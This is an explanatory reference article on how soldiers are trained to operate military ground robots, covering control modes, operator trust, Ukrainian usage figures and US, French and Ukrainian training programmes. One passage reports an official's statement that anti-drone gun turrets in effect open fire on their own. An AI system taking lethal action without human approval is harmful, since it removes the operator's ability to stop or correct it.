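# Training soldiers to work with autonomous robots: how operators adapt and whether they stay in control

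## Military ground robots and what their operators do

A military ground robot is an uncrewed land vehicle or legged machine used for work that would otherwise endanger a soldier, such as hauling ammunition forward or bringing a casualty back. Military writers mostly call the vehicles UGVs, short for unmanned or uncrewed ground vehicles. The operator is a soldier who drives, directs or supervises the machine through an operator control unit, typically a screen showing the robot's camera feed and a controller or tablet for sending commands. Although they are called robots, most of these machines move only when someone steers them.

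Remote driving is much older than the war in Ukraine. The Soviet Union had radio-controlled tanks in the 1930s, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, and by the 2010s American bomb-disposal teams were driving small tracked robots up to roadside bombs in Afghanistan. Small attack drones have since made driving robots an everyday infantry job. They made the last 10 to 20 kilometres before the Ukrainian front so deadly for trucks that ground robots now do much of the carrying there. Other armies have begun to prepare for the same conditions, including that of the United States, which has an experimental robotics platoon. The division of work between soldier and machine is the first thing that determines whether soldiers really control these robots in battle or merely depend on them.

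### The main kinds of robot

Most ground robots at the front carry things. These load carriers are low platforms on wheels or tracks, and their usual load under fire is 200 to 300 kilograms, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026). Bidochko's *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026) says they replace a supply chain in which trucks unload at a rear point, pickups and then motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles take smaller and smaller loads forward, and soldiers carry the rest on their backs for the last stretch. Similar platforms fitted with other equipment lay or clear mines.

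Evacuation vehicles make the same journey in reverse, with a stretcher or an armoured capsule in place of the cargo bed. The operator's mistakes are much more serious on these trips, because tipping the vehicle into a crater can kill the wounded soldier on board rather than just spill a load of water.

Armed robots either carry a turret with a machine gun or grenade launcher, or carry only explosives and make a one-way trip into a dugout or a bridge. NC13, a unit of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, carries out only strike missions of this sort. Its commander says in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026) that one robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days. *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes NC13's operators sitting in a command centre with controllers in hand, in front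 of black-and-white pictures from the battlefield. It also notes that their vehicles struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a trench or a building the way an infantry team can.

Legged scouts, mostly four-legged machines with cameras, are meant to avoid part of that problem. They can climb stairs and rubble and look into a building before soldiers enter it. Most ground robots still run on wheels or tracks, which are mechanically simple, cheap and easy to find spares for, according to *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND.

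Armed robots do only a small share of the work done by military ground robots, though they get most of the attention. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, about 19 of every 20 ground-robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat, according to Bidochko's figures. The manufacturer Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 vehicles to the Ukrainian forces, told Rozouvan (2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*) that its own machines were used in much the same way, but that combat missions were increasing month by month.

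### Four ways to control a robot

The modes of control are easiest to compare on a single job, such as a tracked carrier taking 250 kilograms of water, batteries and ammunition from the last point a truck can reach to an infantry position 20 kilometres away. Bidochko gives typical speeds of up to 15 kilometres an hour, so the trip takes at least 80 minutes one way. Mud, craters and detours can stretch it to many hours.

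In **teleoperation**, the operator drives the robot the whole way, using its camera and a radio or cable link. The operator picks the path, steers around craters, sets the speed and decides when to stop. The robot only converts thumbstick movements into motor power.

Steering a ground robot through its cameras is harder than it looks in video clips. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician, recalls in the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* that he spent nearly forty minutes inching a robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan. None of its four cameras showed what the tracks were about to hit. Every few metres he stopped and switched between camera views to try to work out the shape of the ground, while his team waited in the open.

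The carrier's operator has the same trouble over a much longer distance, and needs the pictures to keep arriving throughout. Ukrainian units switch among radio, Starlink satellite terminals and relays on aerial drones. A fibre-optic cable would be immune to jamming, but Andrii Hrytseniuk, head of the Ukrainian defence-technology agency Brave1, says in *Inside The Effort To Build Ukraine's Ground Robot Arsenal* (Altman, 2026) that very few ground robots use one. The robots have to come back, and a cable usually limits them to a one-way trip.

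**Following waypoints.** Before departure, the operator marks a series of points on a map, and the robot drives from one to the next. The operator chooses the route and has to judge whether the road on the map still exists. The robot steers itself between points and, in better versions, avoids simple obstacles. To do so, it must know its position, usually through satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam. According to Bidochko, most systems called autonomous do no more than this, and their operators still make the important decisions.

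**Following a soldier.** The robot keeps a set distance behind a walking soldier or a lead vehicle. In the early 2000s, American planners wanted a two-ton "mule" to carry supplies behind a four-man squad, according to the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005). The soldier only has to walk where a vehicle can follow, without watching a screen, while software decides how to keep the distance and get past obstacles. On the supply run, though, a soldier would have to walk the 20 kilometres that the robot is meant to spare him. Following is much better suited to carrying a patrol's packs, or to covering the last few hundred metres to a trench, than to an exposed road.

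Under **supervised autonomy**, the robot carries out the task by itself while a person watches and can step in. In October 2026 the Lava regiment, an unmanned-systems unit of Ukraine's National Guard, announced that it had made almost exactly this supply run near Kharkiv. h.ua's *Наземний робот зі ШІ пройшов 93% маршруту на Харківському напрямку* (2026) explains the method. A separate robot first drove the route and scanned it with lidar, a laser that measures distances, to build a three-dimensional model. The supply vehicle then followed the model while its cameras picked out road, verge and obstacles, and software chose how to move. The operator could correct the route and set the speed for particular stretches. The robot drove 93 per cent of the 20 kilometres by itself, and the operator took over for the other 1.4 kilometres.

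That handover happened in front of dense vegetation, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026). The trial was meant to prepare for weak or missing radio links, and to let the operator look out for drones, mines and ambushes instead of watching the robot's every movement. Lava eventually wants one operator to run a group of robots, which would increase what researchers call the span of control.

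Lava's 93 per cent was well above the norm. InternetUA also reports that the software can so far manage, on average, only 20 to 30 per cent of typical routes, because of difficult ground and barriers. Experimental vehicles had reached similar figures to Lava's 22 years earlier, though without an enemy present. In November 2004 Charles Shoemaker of the US Army Research Laboratory told a National Research Council workshop that, in 600 kilometres of runs, they had covered 93 per cent of the distance autonomously at one test site and 96 per cent in an urban area. Measured by time, the share was only about 88 per cent, so the vehicles were slower on the short stretches that needed a human. A percentage of distance also doesn't show how much warning an operator gets before the hard part, which matters most to him.

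### In the loop and on the loop

A human *in* the loop takes part in every decision, and the system waits until that person acts or approves. A human *on* the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, say an on-the-loop operator can give up control and take a passive role during normal operation, then make decisions at critical moments. They add that an operator far from the machine has limited information and context, and so has to rely on the machine more.

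On the supply run, the soldier who teleoperates the carrier is in the loop. Lava's operator was on it, except for those 1.4 kilometres.

The phrases fit individual tasks better than whole vehicles. An armed robot might follow waypoints by itself while a person fires every shot. It is unclear how far people still control firing on the newest gun turrets. Hrytseniuk told Altman that the turrets' software recognises, classifies and tracks targets, then recommends an action to the operator, which would keep a human in the loop. But when Altman asked whether the turrets, used here against drones, in effect open fire on their own, Hrytseniuk said yes and declined to give details. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, states that weapons that find, select and attack targets independently do not exist on the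 Ukrainian battlefield. That is hard to reconcile with Hrytseniuk's answer, and makers and officials disclose too little about turret software for an outsider to resolve the conflict.

### Trust, reliance and a test of control

An operator on the loop has to keep deciding how closely to watch the robot. That decision depends on *trust*, the expectation that the robot will do its task even though the outcome is uncertain. Rindfuss and colleagues use Lee and See's definition, in which the person who trusts is also vulnerable, with something to lose if the machine fails. *Reliance* is what the operator then does, such as leaving the steering to the robot or checking it.

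Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the robot is in the present conditions, so neither high nor low trust is good or bad in itself. Lava's vehicle deserved much trust on a scanned road but very little at a wall of bushes. An operator with calibrated trust would watch the sky while it drove on the road and have both thumbs on the controls before it reached the bushes.

Being able to intervene does not yet amount to control. A stop button is of little use to someone who has not noticed that anything is wrong. The working test here therefore has five parts. It is this reference's own yardstick and comes from no army's manual. An operator is in control who

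1. knows what the robot is doing,
2. can predict what it will do next,
3. notices its errors,
4. can stop it in time, and
5. can carry on without it.

As long as the video feed works, a soldier teleoperating the carrier passes the first two parts almost automatically, because the robot does only what he tells it to. He is less certain to notice errors, as Rivero's four cameras show. With supervised autonomy, the first three parts become the difficult ones, because an operator who is searching the sky for drones is not watching the carrier.

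The fifth part concerns the unit as much as the operator. Bidochko reports that ground robots handle up to 90 per cent of deliveries in Ukraine's 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment. A position that gets nearly all its water this way depends on the robots, no matter how skilled their operators are.

### Scale and autonomy in late 2026

Ukraine uses ground robots on a scale that no other country has reported, and its Defence Ministry publishes a monthly count. The January to August 2026 figures below are from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, and the October figure is from Farrell (2026), *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*.

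| Month (2026) | Missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 |
| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
| May | 14,059 |
| June | 16,664 |
| July | 19,940 |
| August | 25,143 |
| October | 31,398 |

These are Ukraine's own numbers, and units have a reason to overstate them. Farrell explains that each successful mission a unit logs in Delta, the army's battlefield-management software, earns it points to spend on equipment. Failed runs apparently do not count.

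Some of the early growth may also reflect units joining the reporting system, because Delta gained the option to report robot supply and evacuation missions only at the end of 2025 (LB.ua, 2026). This fits Bidochko's figures, which show that the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May. Dividing the ministry's mission counts by these figures gives roughly 60 missions per unit in both months, so the average unit was not using robots more in May than in January.

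Official Ukrainian tallies also sometimes disagree with one another. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that claim alongside the General Staff's separate total of 3,213 for the whole period since 2022. The mission count is probably right to an order of magnitude, but its last three digits are less reliable.

No published count appears to divide these missions into remotely driven and autonomous ones, but the indirect evidence all suggests that most are remotely driven. RAND's April 2026 commentary describes ground robots as still mostly remotely operated, with autonomy confined to particular tasks such as highlighting enemy positions. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator. She also cites an estimate by the head of the manufacturer Ark Robotics that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat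 are truly autonomous, but that is one executive's guess and it is not limited to ground robots.

The Lava trial may be the best clue to how much people still control these robots. If a regiment that specialises in unmanned systems completed its first autonomous supply mission in combat only in October 2026, then people must have steered the robots, or at least set their routes, in nearly all of that month's 31,398 missions. Nobody seems to have recorded how many of those missions ran partly on waypoints, with the operator's hands off the controls.

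## The stages of training, from first handling to mock battle

Training starts with driving, because most ground robots still need a driver. The soldier then learns where the robot belongs in a fight and how to use it against an enemy who is trying to wreck it. Few armies have published how they teach this. The fullest account comes from Fort Moore in Georgia (now Fort Benning again), where the US Army set up its first platoon of soldiers and robots in September 2023. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes how the platoon trained over the following months.

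The unit had 18 infantry soldiers, all from a company that the Army keeps for experiments. Four formed the headquarters, five flew aerial drones and nine ran the ground robots. The main ground robot was the ORIGIN, a load carrier with an autonomy kit and usually a remotely operated machine gun. Each ORIGIN needed two soldiers, an operator and a team leader who also fired the gun. Two of the three ORIGIN teams had a third soldier, who steered a four-legged scout robot.

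The platoon trained by "crawl, walk, run", the Army's usual phrase for starting with simple tasks and adding difficulty. Soldiers first handled the equipment, then leaders did planning exercises, and finally the platoon moved on to mock battle.

### Crawl: handling the equipment

In the first stage, the soldiers handled and operated the machines with help from the manufacturers' field representatives and trainers from the Army's development command. The equipment included ground robots and several kinds of aerial drone, some of them armed. Young and Winstead report that the soldiers became proficient with all of it in a week and reached "complete mastery", which included troubleshooting, in roughly two.

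Those times are short for so much equipment. They may well be right for what they cover, but Young and Winstead do not define proficiency or mastery. They report no test, pass mark or count of soldiers who fell behind, and they do not say how much the soldiers still remembered a few months later. They also had no comparison group, such as soldiers who trained for longer or without the manufacturers' staff. Young and Winstead are leaders of the unit, reporting on their own programme in an article meant to help bring robots into other units.

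The soldiers may also have been quicker learners than most. Young and Winstead advise commanders to choose the right people for such a platoon. According to the U.S. Army's *Embracing Techcraft*, leaders moved at least one soldier, a private first class named Marsh, to the robotics platoon after noticing during an experiment how good he was with technology.

Units also differ in what they mean by "mastery." The 2nd Cavalry Regiment, an American unit stationed in Germany, gave each soldier in its new drone sections 200 to 300 hours of training, according to the U.S. Army's *Revolutionizing Warfare*. At 40 hours a week, that is five to seven and a half weeks. Those soldiers flew aerial drones and also learned to build and repair them, so their training isn't directly comparable to the two-week figure, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that two weeks is only initial training.

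More importantly, both of the platoon's figures measure skill with the equipment, which helps with only part of what an operator has to decide in battle. If the picture from an ORIGIN freezes during the crawl, it is a technical fault, and someone who can find the cause is standing nearby. In battle, the same frozen picture could mean a flat battery, a hill blocking the radio, jamming, or a destroyed robot. The operator has to decide whether to wait, send someone to look, or give the robot up, while the rest of the platoon waits for him or moves off without him.

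Two weeks of handling could plausibly teach an operator two of the skills in the five-part test of control, knowing what the robot is doing and predicting what it will do next, at least on familiar ground. They provide much less evidence of whether he would notice an error while watching for the enemy or stop the robot in time, and no evidence of whether the platoon could carry on without it.

### Walk: exercises without troops

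The second stage, mainly for leaders, consisted of tactical exercises without troops, in which commanders go through a plan on the ground or on a map while nobody manoeuvres. The platoon's leaders used them to practise coordinating drones, ground robots and riflemen, and to work out how the robots would change the speed and shape of an attack. They needed the practice because the platoon fights in layers, with drones furthest forward, then ground robots, then soldiers, and a plan has to keep all three from running into one another.

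Such exercises are cheap, and a leader can try a bad idea without breaking anything. Their weakness is that every robot does what the plan assumes, with batteries lasting and radios reaching as far as the leader expects. By the end of this stage, the leaders could write a plan that used robots, but nobody yet knew whether the robots could carry it out.

Fort Benning has since turned this kind of exercise into a course. Murnin (2026), in *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*, describes a three-week pilot that began in February 2026 for officers from first lieutenant to major and for senior sergeants. The first week covers types of autonomous systems and ground robots, and ends with an exercise in which each student, as commander of an infantry company with robots attached, makes a plan and tries to carry it out. In the second week, students learn about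 small drones, radio frequencies, and the effects of terrain and weather, then plan a defence as commander of an armoured company. The third week covers leadership and ethics and ends with an attack exercise.

The course director, Captain Alison Darby, told Murnin that during the first exercise an instructor plays "a thinking, adaptive enemy" and feeds the students new events as the plan unfolds. This tests a leader's judgement more than a fixed scenario would. But the instructor can only introduce events he has thought of, and problems like a robot getting stuck in a ditch are usually unexpected.

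### Run: mock battle against a free opponent

In the last stage, the platoon and its robots ran short mock missions, which the Army calls situational training exercises, against soldiers who were free to fight as they liked. The platoon did these first on its own and then as part of a company. Some of the exercises took place at Fort Moore during the 2024 Army Expeditionary Warrior Experiment, where the company also worked with British, German and Dutch units.

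The stage ended in March 2024 at Project Convergence Capstone 4, a large experiment at the National Training Center, the Army's desert training ground at Fort Irwin in California. There the platoon served under a cavalry squadron from Kansas and a parachute battalion from North Carolina. Its opponent was the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, known as Blackhorse, whose regular job is to play the enemy. The platoon also took part in the Army's first live-fire exercise to combine robots and soldiers at battalion level.

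By then the soldiers could do much more than drive the robots. The ground section leader directed the ORIGINs as he would machine-gun teams, setting their rate of fire and keeping their fire on the target. When a rifle platoon cleared a building, the operators of the four-legged scouts joined the leading squad and told it what was behind a wall or up a flight of stairs. Young and Winstead write that the drones destroyed whole platoons before any soldier had fired a shot, and that the ground robots drew fire away from people, although riflemen often opened fire before the robots could make first contact.

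The ground robots still needed sturdier construction, better power supplies and a link that worked at longer range. The best reason to hold a mock battle is that it reveals such problems, because somebody has to drive the robot a long way over bad ground.

The exercises are weaker evidence about the operators. Young and Winstead do not report how many missions the platoon ran, how many robots it lost or how often an operator misread what his robot was doing. They also do not report whether the same companies fought the same missions without robots, so readers cannot tell how much of the success came from training and how much from the extra guns and cameras. A mock battle also cannot reproduce the fear of being killed or weeks of poor sleep.

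Few units could easily repeat the programme. Young and Winstead warn commanders that a platoon like this needs airspace and several kinds of radio frequency, as well as land, to train properly. A battalion that lacks them can still do the crawl and walk stages, and may be tempted to stop there.

### Qualification and soldier trials

Large armed vehicles also require safety training, because a mistake with one can kill a bystander on the training ground. *Robotic readiness* (Gourley, 2024) describes how the Army prepared soldiers for prototypes of its Robotic Combat Vehicle. The shortest training led to a safety release, which cleared a soldier to operate the vehicle in one test. The longest was full operator training by certified Army instructors. A safety release shows only that a soldier is unlikely to hurt anyone by accident, so reports of soldiers driving a robot in a trial don't show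 how well they could fight with it.

In the summer of 2024 the Army held a longer trial, Pilot 24, at Fort Irwin. This time a squadron of Blackhorse, the platoon's opponent in March, was to use robots too, along with soldiers from other units. Before the first of two mock campaigns, the operators drove for miles, partly by remote control and partly in automated convoy. They walked the terrain, studied an urban area and practised working over a long-range network. They were also due to complete crew proficiency evaluations and gunnery.

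Gunnery and crew evaluations normally have a pass standard, which the Fort Moore figures lack. An army could test whether two weeks of training is enough by giving operators this kind of evaluation at the end of the two weeks and again six months later. A pass would still show only part of what an operator needs, because a target on a range doesn't jam the radio or move behind a house.

Pilot 24 belonged to a long series of trials in which soldiers use a prototype and report back on it. FedScoop described an early one at Fort Carson in Colorado, where soldiers had a "platoon of robots" in their daily training for six weeks. *2CR Tests Cutting Edge Robotic Tech During xTech|Edge* (Saldivar, 2026) describes a trial in March 2026, when a squadron of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment spent eleven days testing manufacturers' ground robots on infantry tasks at Grafenwöhr in Germany. Soldiers learn something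 from these trials, but the designers and the officials who buy the equipment learn the most, so counting the trials as operator training would make the Army look better prepared than it is.

### Simulators and rising risk

There are never enough prototypes for every soldier to train on. Major General Ross Coffman, who then led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, said that soldiers who could not get a robot learned to fight with one in a computer-simulated game, according to FedScoop. The Fort Moore platoon also mixed live exercises with "virtual" ones, in which real people operate simulated equipment, and "constructive" ones, in which the computer simulates the troops as well.

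A simulator lets a beginner tip a robot into a crater twenty times in an afternoon, or repeat a rare event until they recognise it at once. Its weaknesses depend on the underlying model, but mud and muddy camera lenses are hard to simulate. None of the armies mentioned here appears to have published a comparison of operators trained in a simulator with operators trained on the real machine, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

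Professional operators of remote machines recommend using both, in a fixed order. Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 expert operators of remotely controlled arms for *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency*. Four worked on nuclear reactors and decommissioning, three underwater, three in surgery and three in bomb disposal. The researchers gave a requirement 3 points each time an interviewee treated it as essential, 2 if the system should have it, 1 if it was optional and minus 3 if it was unwanted, then divided the total by 13.

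A thorough engineering understanding of what the system can and cannot do scored 2.54, because 11 of the 13 participants called it essential. One of the bomb-disposal operators said this is what "differentiates between a user and a good user". Gradual exposure scored 1.85, and long practice on one particular system scored 1.54. Ten of the 13 wanted machines to be tested first in software, then in a physical mock-up and finally in the real setting, with risk and realism rising at each step. Louca and colleagues apply the same order to training people.

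If they are right, the second week at Fort Moore was more useful than the first. Learning to trace a fault teaches an operator why the robot behaves as it does, which helps with much more than repairs. For example, he can guess from a slow turn that a track is clogged before the robot stops.

Another bomb-disposal operator described how experience helps with a routine job, opening a car door with a robot arm. The gripper can slip as the door swings, leaving the operator less than a second to react. Over a wireless link the picture may be one or two seconds late, so he sees the slip too late to stop it. Experienced operators know from the start whether they have a good grip. His team also found it simpler to tape and zip-tie a crowbar to the robot and hook the door open.

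With practice, operators can compensate for considerable delay. One underwater operator described a fault that delayed every command by about two seconds. After some time using the faulty system, his colleagues could do their usual maintenance work again, including connecting delicate components. Louca and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training with a 0.6-second delay improved operators' performance for at least a week.

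The interviews record what experts believe, and nobody has yet tested whether operators who train this way perform better. They also concern robot arms, mostly used outside combat. One recommendation fits combat poorly. The experts wanted operators to spend long hours on a machine that seldom fails, because that builds trust, but an operator whose robot never fails in training gets no practice at catching failures, which is a reason to plant deliberate errors in the exercises.

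### Courses and contests in France and Ukraine

France has used a contest called CoHoMa, from the French for human-machine collaboration, to find out what robots can do with soldiers. The third edition ran for several weeks in spring 2025 at a base west of Paris. Malay Mail's *France wants combat-ready robots by 2040, early models tested in battlefield drills* reports that robots on legs, wheels and tracks had to get past obstacles, avoid traps and show that they could hold ground against an enemy. Engineers, researchers and defence companies took part alongside the military.

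The generals who attended were cautious. "The robot must facilitate combat, not hold it back," said Tony Maffeis, head of the army's technical branch, and the robots still struggled on rough terrain. The ground robots also needed aerial drones to guide them, so the company Thales had built one with a launch pad for a drone that scouts for obstacles and maps a route. A ground-robot operator may therefore have to learn to work with a drone pilot from the start, as he would have done at Fort Moore. However, CoHoMa is a better test of machines than of soldiers. The army wanted to know what to buy, and it expected to use the robots first to carry supplies.

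Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade runs a school for ground robots with an 11-day course for soldiers and a basic 5-day one for civilians, who learn less because the brigade wants to protect military secrets, according to Media Center Ukraine (2025). The programme covers engineering work, supply and combat robots. The armed forces have also opened a school, where soldiers learn to operate about ten types of ground robot, and plan to add simulators to it, according to Bukvy's *Ukraine’s Armed Forces launch 1st school for drone operators*.

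Eleven days is close to the time Young and Winstead report for handling and troubleshooting. This gives their figures some support, since a brigade at war has good reason not to send soldiers out before they can drive. But 11 days could equally be all the brigade can spare. For many graduates the next stage is presumably a real supply run, perhaps with an experienced crew beside them.

There is also a sound argument against making such courses much longer. In *Teaching the humans in the loop*, a study of Ukrainian training for unmanned systems published by the London School of Economics, Matlack and Gill observe that a system made today will be vulnerable to new jamming and other countermeasures within six months. A soldier who spent four of those months in a classroom would have little time left to use what he had learned about that model. Short courses with frequent refreshers suit this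 pace better, provided that units actually hold the refreshers. They call the training of operators "chronically under-researched", and test results are hard to find.

Ukraine also trains the officers who will send the robots out. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that more than 1,100 officers have been through a course in which company and platoon commanders train with staff officers and plan missions in Delta. The course emphasises unmanned systems, including ground robots, and its instructors have fought in the war. According to Nordic Defence Sector, Ukrainian and Swedish training centres developed a different course that is open to foreign officers. Mukhina (2026), in *Built by Ukrainian officers from real combat*, reports that this course has earned "NATO Selected" status and has trained officers from more than ten countries. The course explains how drones affect war but does not train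 operators.

In November 2026, 20 teams of Ukrainian operators competed over two days in the Lviv region, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Compete in Challenges Designed to Save Soldiers’ Lives*. They raced their robots, drove them through an obstacle course of mud, logs and tyres, and carried out a simulated medical evacuation. The judges scored both the machines and the operators' precision.

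The evacuation was the most demanding test of judgement. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Hosts First Competition on Evacuating the Wounded Using UGVs* (2026) reports that each crew worked from a command post, as it would at the front. A teammate stood beside a wounded mannequin at the pick-up point, and the crew had to direct him by video or radio. Judges assessed the mission planning and the medical work. The 93rd Mechanised Brigade won, ahead of a special operations regiment.

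Unlike a course for beginners, an event like this puts experienced crews side by side on the same ground, so everyone can see who drives better and ask how. With 20 scored teams, it could also provide the comparison missing from the Fort Moore figures, if the organisers recorded how each crew had trained and for how long. But nobody was attacking the robots in Lviv, so the obstacle course results may not show which crew would do best under drone attack.

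### Specialists or every soldier

An army can give a few people long training or give everyone a little. The United States is trying both.

On 2 October 2026 the first ten robotics technicians graduated at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. Their specialty has the code 390A, and all ten are warrant officers, technical experts who rank between sergeants and commissioned officers. *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the course lasts 19 weeks. The students wrote code, learned about artificial intelligence and worked with ground robots, aerial drones, sensors and electronic-warfare equipment. Some of this work used mesh networks, in which each machine passes on the others' signals.

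The soldiers also learned to counter enemy robots and to build machines that navigate with onboard sensors, without satellite navigation or radio. In the final task, they had to design, print and program a new robotic system under field conditions (Slayton, 2026, *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*).

Selection was strict. Candidates went through a psychological assessment, interviews, several reviews of their records and a test of basic coding, software and robotics. One graduate, now an instructor on the next course, told Lawrence that he had not been sure he would get in, despite nearly two decades of experience with drones.

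Special forces wanted a separate robotics job because their soldiers already had too much to learn. Chief Warrant Officer Jerry Brown said in a statement that robotics "cannot be an additional task or an additional hat" for a member of a 12-man team (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). The technology also changes too quickly for a soldier to follow as a side duty. *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation* (Tucker, 2026) describes keeping up with these changes as the main part of the job.

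The 390A technician is mainly an adviser. Graduates go to brigades and special forces groups, formations of thousands of people, where they tell commanders how to use robots. The special operations school's other courses also separate operators from technical specialists. One trains operators to pilot and maintain the machines. Another, which lasts 18 weeks, trains "integrators" to take a system apart and rebuild it for a new purpose, and ends with a two-week exercise against an opponent free to choose its own tactics (Wasickanin, 2026, *Forging Overmatch*). Ten technicians, or even a few hundred, would improve planning and repairs across the Army, but they would not put a better-trained soldier at the controls of any particular robot.

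An essay from the Modern War Institute argues that specialists are needed at lower levels too. Its author ran operations for a battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division on a deployment under US Central Command, where he saw a single computer at a launch site take in up to 20 sensor feeds at once. In such a unit, he argues, the hard part of the specialist's job is now checking the software's detections, spotting false alarms and noticing when an algorithm is getting worse, rather than flying. He thinks soldiers who do this as an extra duty after a short qualification course will not be good enough, and he wants a permanent career field inside the infantry and armour, modelled on mortar crews.

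His evidence comes from one brigade and mostly from aircraft, and he doesn't measure anyone's performance. His argument still applies to ground robots, because there too autonomy changes the operator's job from driving to supervising. Operators get constant practice at driving when they drive, but supervising gives them hardly any practice at catching errors unless someone arranges it. As robots steer themselves more, driving skill, which is what a week's handling teaches best, matters less.

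The 2nd Cavalry Regiment takes the other approach. At a conference in October 2026, its leaders set out "new basics" for their soldiers, which include operating drones, defending against them and using ground robots (Stassis, 2026, *US soldiers must train on ‘new basics’ of unmanned systems, officials say*). They want one standard and one baseline. The wider Army has moved the same way with aerial drones. It is closing an experimental 600-person drone battalion, formed less than a year earlier, and wants drones in every squad (Sampson, 2026, *As experimental drone battalion ends, Army aims to push drones*). Members of Congress have asked how the Army will keep learning from Ukraine without the battalion.

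The practical reason to train everyone is that the operator may be wounded. If nobody else can drive the robot, it stops where it is, perhaps with a casualty on board. A rifleman who has driven one for a few days could at least drive it back. Riflemen who have never handled a robot also find it harder to judge what it can do for them.

All new American soldiers now get some familiarisation with drones in basic training, but those who enter the new aerial-drone specialty, 15X, train for another 15 weeks (Nieberg, 2026, *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*). The officer in charge told Nieberg that a soldier used to learn one rifle and now has, in effect, 30 weapons to master.

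| Training | Who takes it | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Moore platoon, crawl stage | Infantry soldiers | 1 to 2 weeks | Young and Winstead |
| 3rd Assault Brigade's school | Ukrainian soldiers | 11 days | Media Center Ukraine |
| Fort Benning tactics course | Officers and senior sergeants | 3 weeks | Murnin |
| 15X | Aerial-drone specialists | 15 weeks | Nieberg |
| Integrators' course | Special operations soldiers | 18 weeks | Wasickanin |
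| 390A | Warrant officers | 19 weeks | Lawrence |

The 2nd Cavalry Regiment uses both approaches, with specialist drone sections as well as its new basics. On 1 October 2026 the acting Secretary of the Army ordered posts for 390A and 15X soldiers in "all applicable Army units", according to Slayton. But neither specialty covers driving a ground robot, the job that matters most here, since a 15X flies aircraft and a 390A advises a commander. The regular infantry soldier who drives a ground robot seems to have no career field of his own, and his training still depends largely on what his unit can arrange.

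Training every soldier to a baseline also takes time. Sampson (2026) reports in *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* that in December 2026 a senior leader of the same 2nd Cavalry Regiment called for renewed attention to maps and compasses, because satellite navigation and radio may fail in a future war. A squad falls back on those skills when its robot is gone, and the training calendar now has to fit both them and robot training.

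## Moving and fighting alongside robots: pace, position and workload

A moving infantry unit tries to keep its soldiers close enough to help one another but far enough apart that a single burst of fire cannot hit them all. Robots at the front make this harder because they rarely move at walking pace and somebody has to steer or watch them. The unit may have to wait for its robots or may get ahead of them. It must also decide where to place the operator and how many robots to give him. These choices largely determine whether he still controls the robots under fire.

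### Aircraft, ground robots, then soldiers

The forward line of own troops is the furthest forward position of an army's own soldiers. The American platoon at Fort Moore worked with two more lines ahead of that line, one in the air and one on the ground, which Young and Winstead call forward lines of robotics. In an attack, scout drones fly out first to inspect the route and the places where leaders expect to find the enemy. Armed drones strike what is found by the scout drones, which stay overhead to check the damage. The ground robots follow, so that any enemy who survived the drones fires at a robot first and gives away his position before the riflemen close in.

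A camera low on a vehicle cannot see behind a bank or into a hollow, so soldiers also flew small drones ahead of the ORIGINs, the platoon's main ground robots, to check such places. The ORIGIN could carry a camera on a mast and a drone on a cable, but it could not drive with them raised. The drones relayed the radio signal too, which let the ground robots go further from their operators. Young and Winstead would like the platoon to have an extra aircraft just to relay the signal.

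The distance between the ground robots and the riflemen behind them is a compromise. If the robots are only 100 metres ahead, the riflemen can see and shoot at whatever the robots meet, but the enemy can also shoot at the riflemen. If the robots are two kilometres ahead, they may lose contact behind the first ridge, and the rifle platoon needs about half an hour to walk up and make use of what they have found. The best distance changes with the ground, so leaders have to set it for each stretch of the route.

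At Fort Moore, the platoon leader decided where every robot went, and he and his platoon sergeant rode in separate vehicles so that each could be near a different trouble spot. The drone teams had to halt to launch their aircraft, but could then control a scout drone from a moving vehicle.

### Troops who wait for the robot

Gérard de Boisboissel, a research engineer at the French army's officer academy, suggests that robots could speed up an attack in *Le comportement du fantassin dans le combat robotisé*, an essay on how infantrymen behave in combat with robots. Many soldiers wait to see others move before they move themselves, he writes, so a robot that drives forward on the leader's order can get a hesitant unit moving. He compares this with the French light tanks that led infantry forward in 1918.

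In the demonstration exercises de Boisboissel describes, however, the robots mostly slowed everyone down. Soldiers walking in front kept turning round to check that the robot was following. At every stream or patch of woodland, the main effort was making sure the robot could get through. Before each new phase, the whole unit waited until the robot was in position. He finds this dependence worrying if the unit cannot end it.

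This is one observer's impression, without timings. The troops also had an extra reason to wait for the robot, because organisers put on demonstrations partly to show the machine working. But the problem he describes is plausible. A robot that holds up a platoon for five minutes at each of six obstacles delays it by half an hour, and drones can find soldiers more easily when they are standing still.

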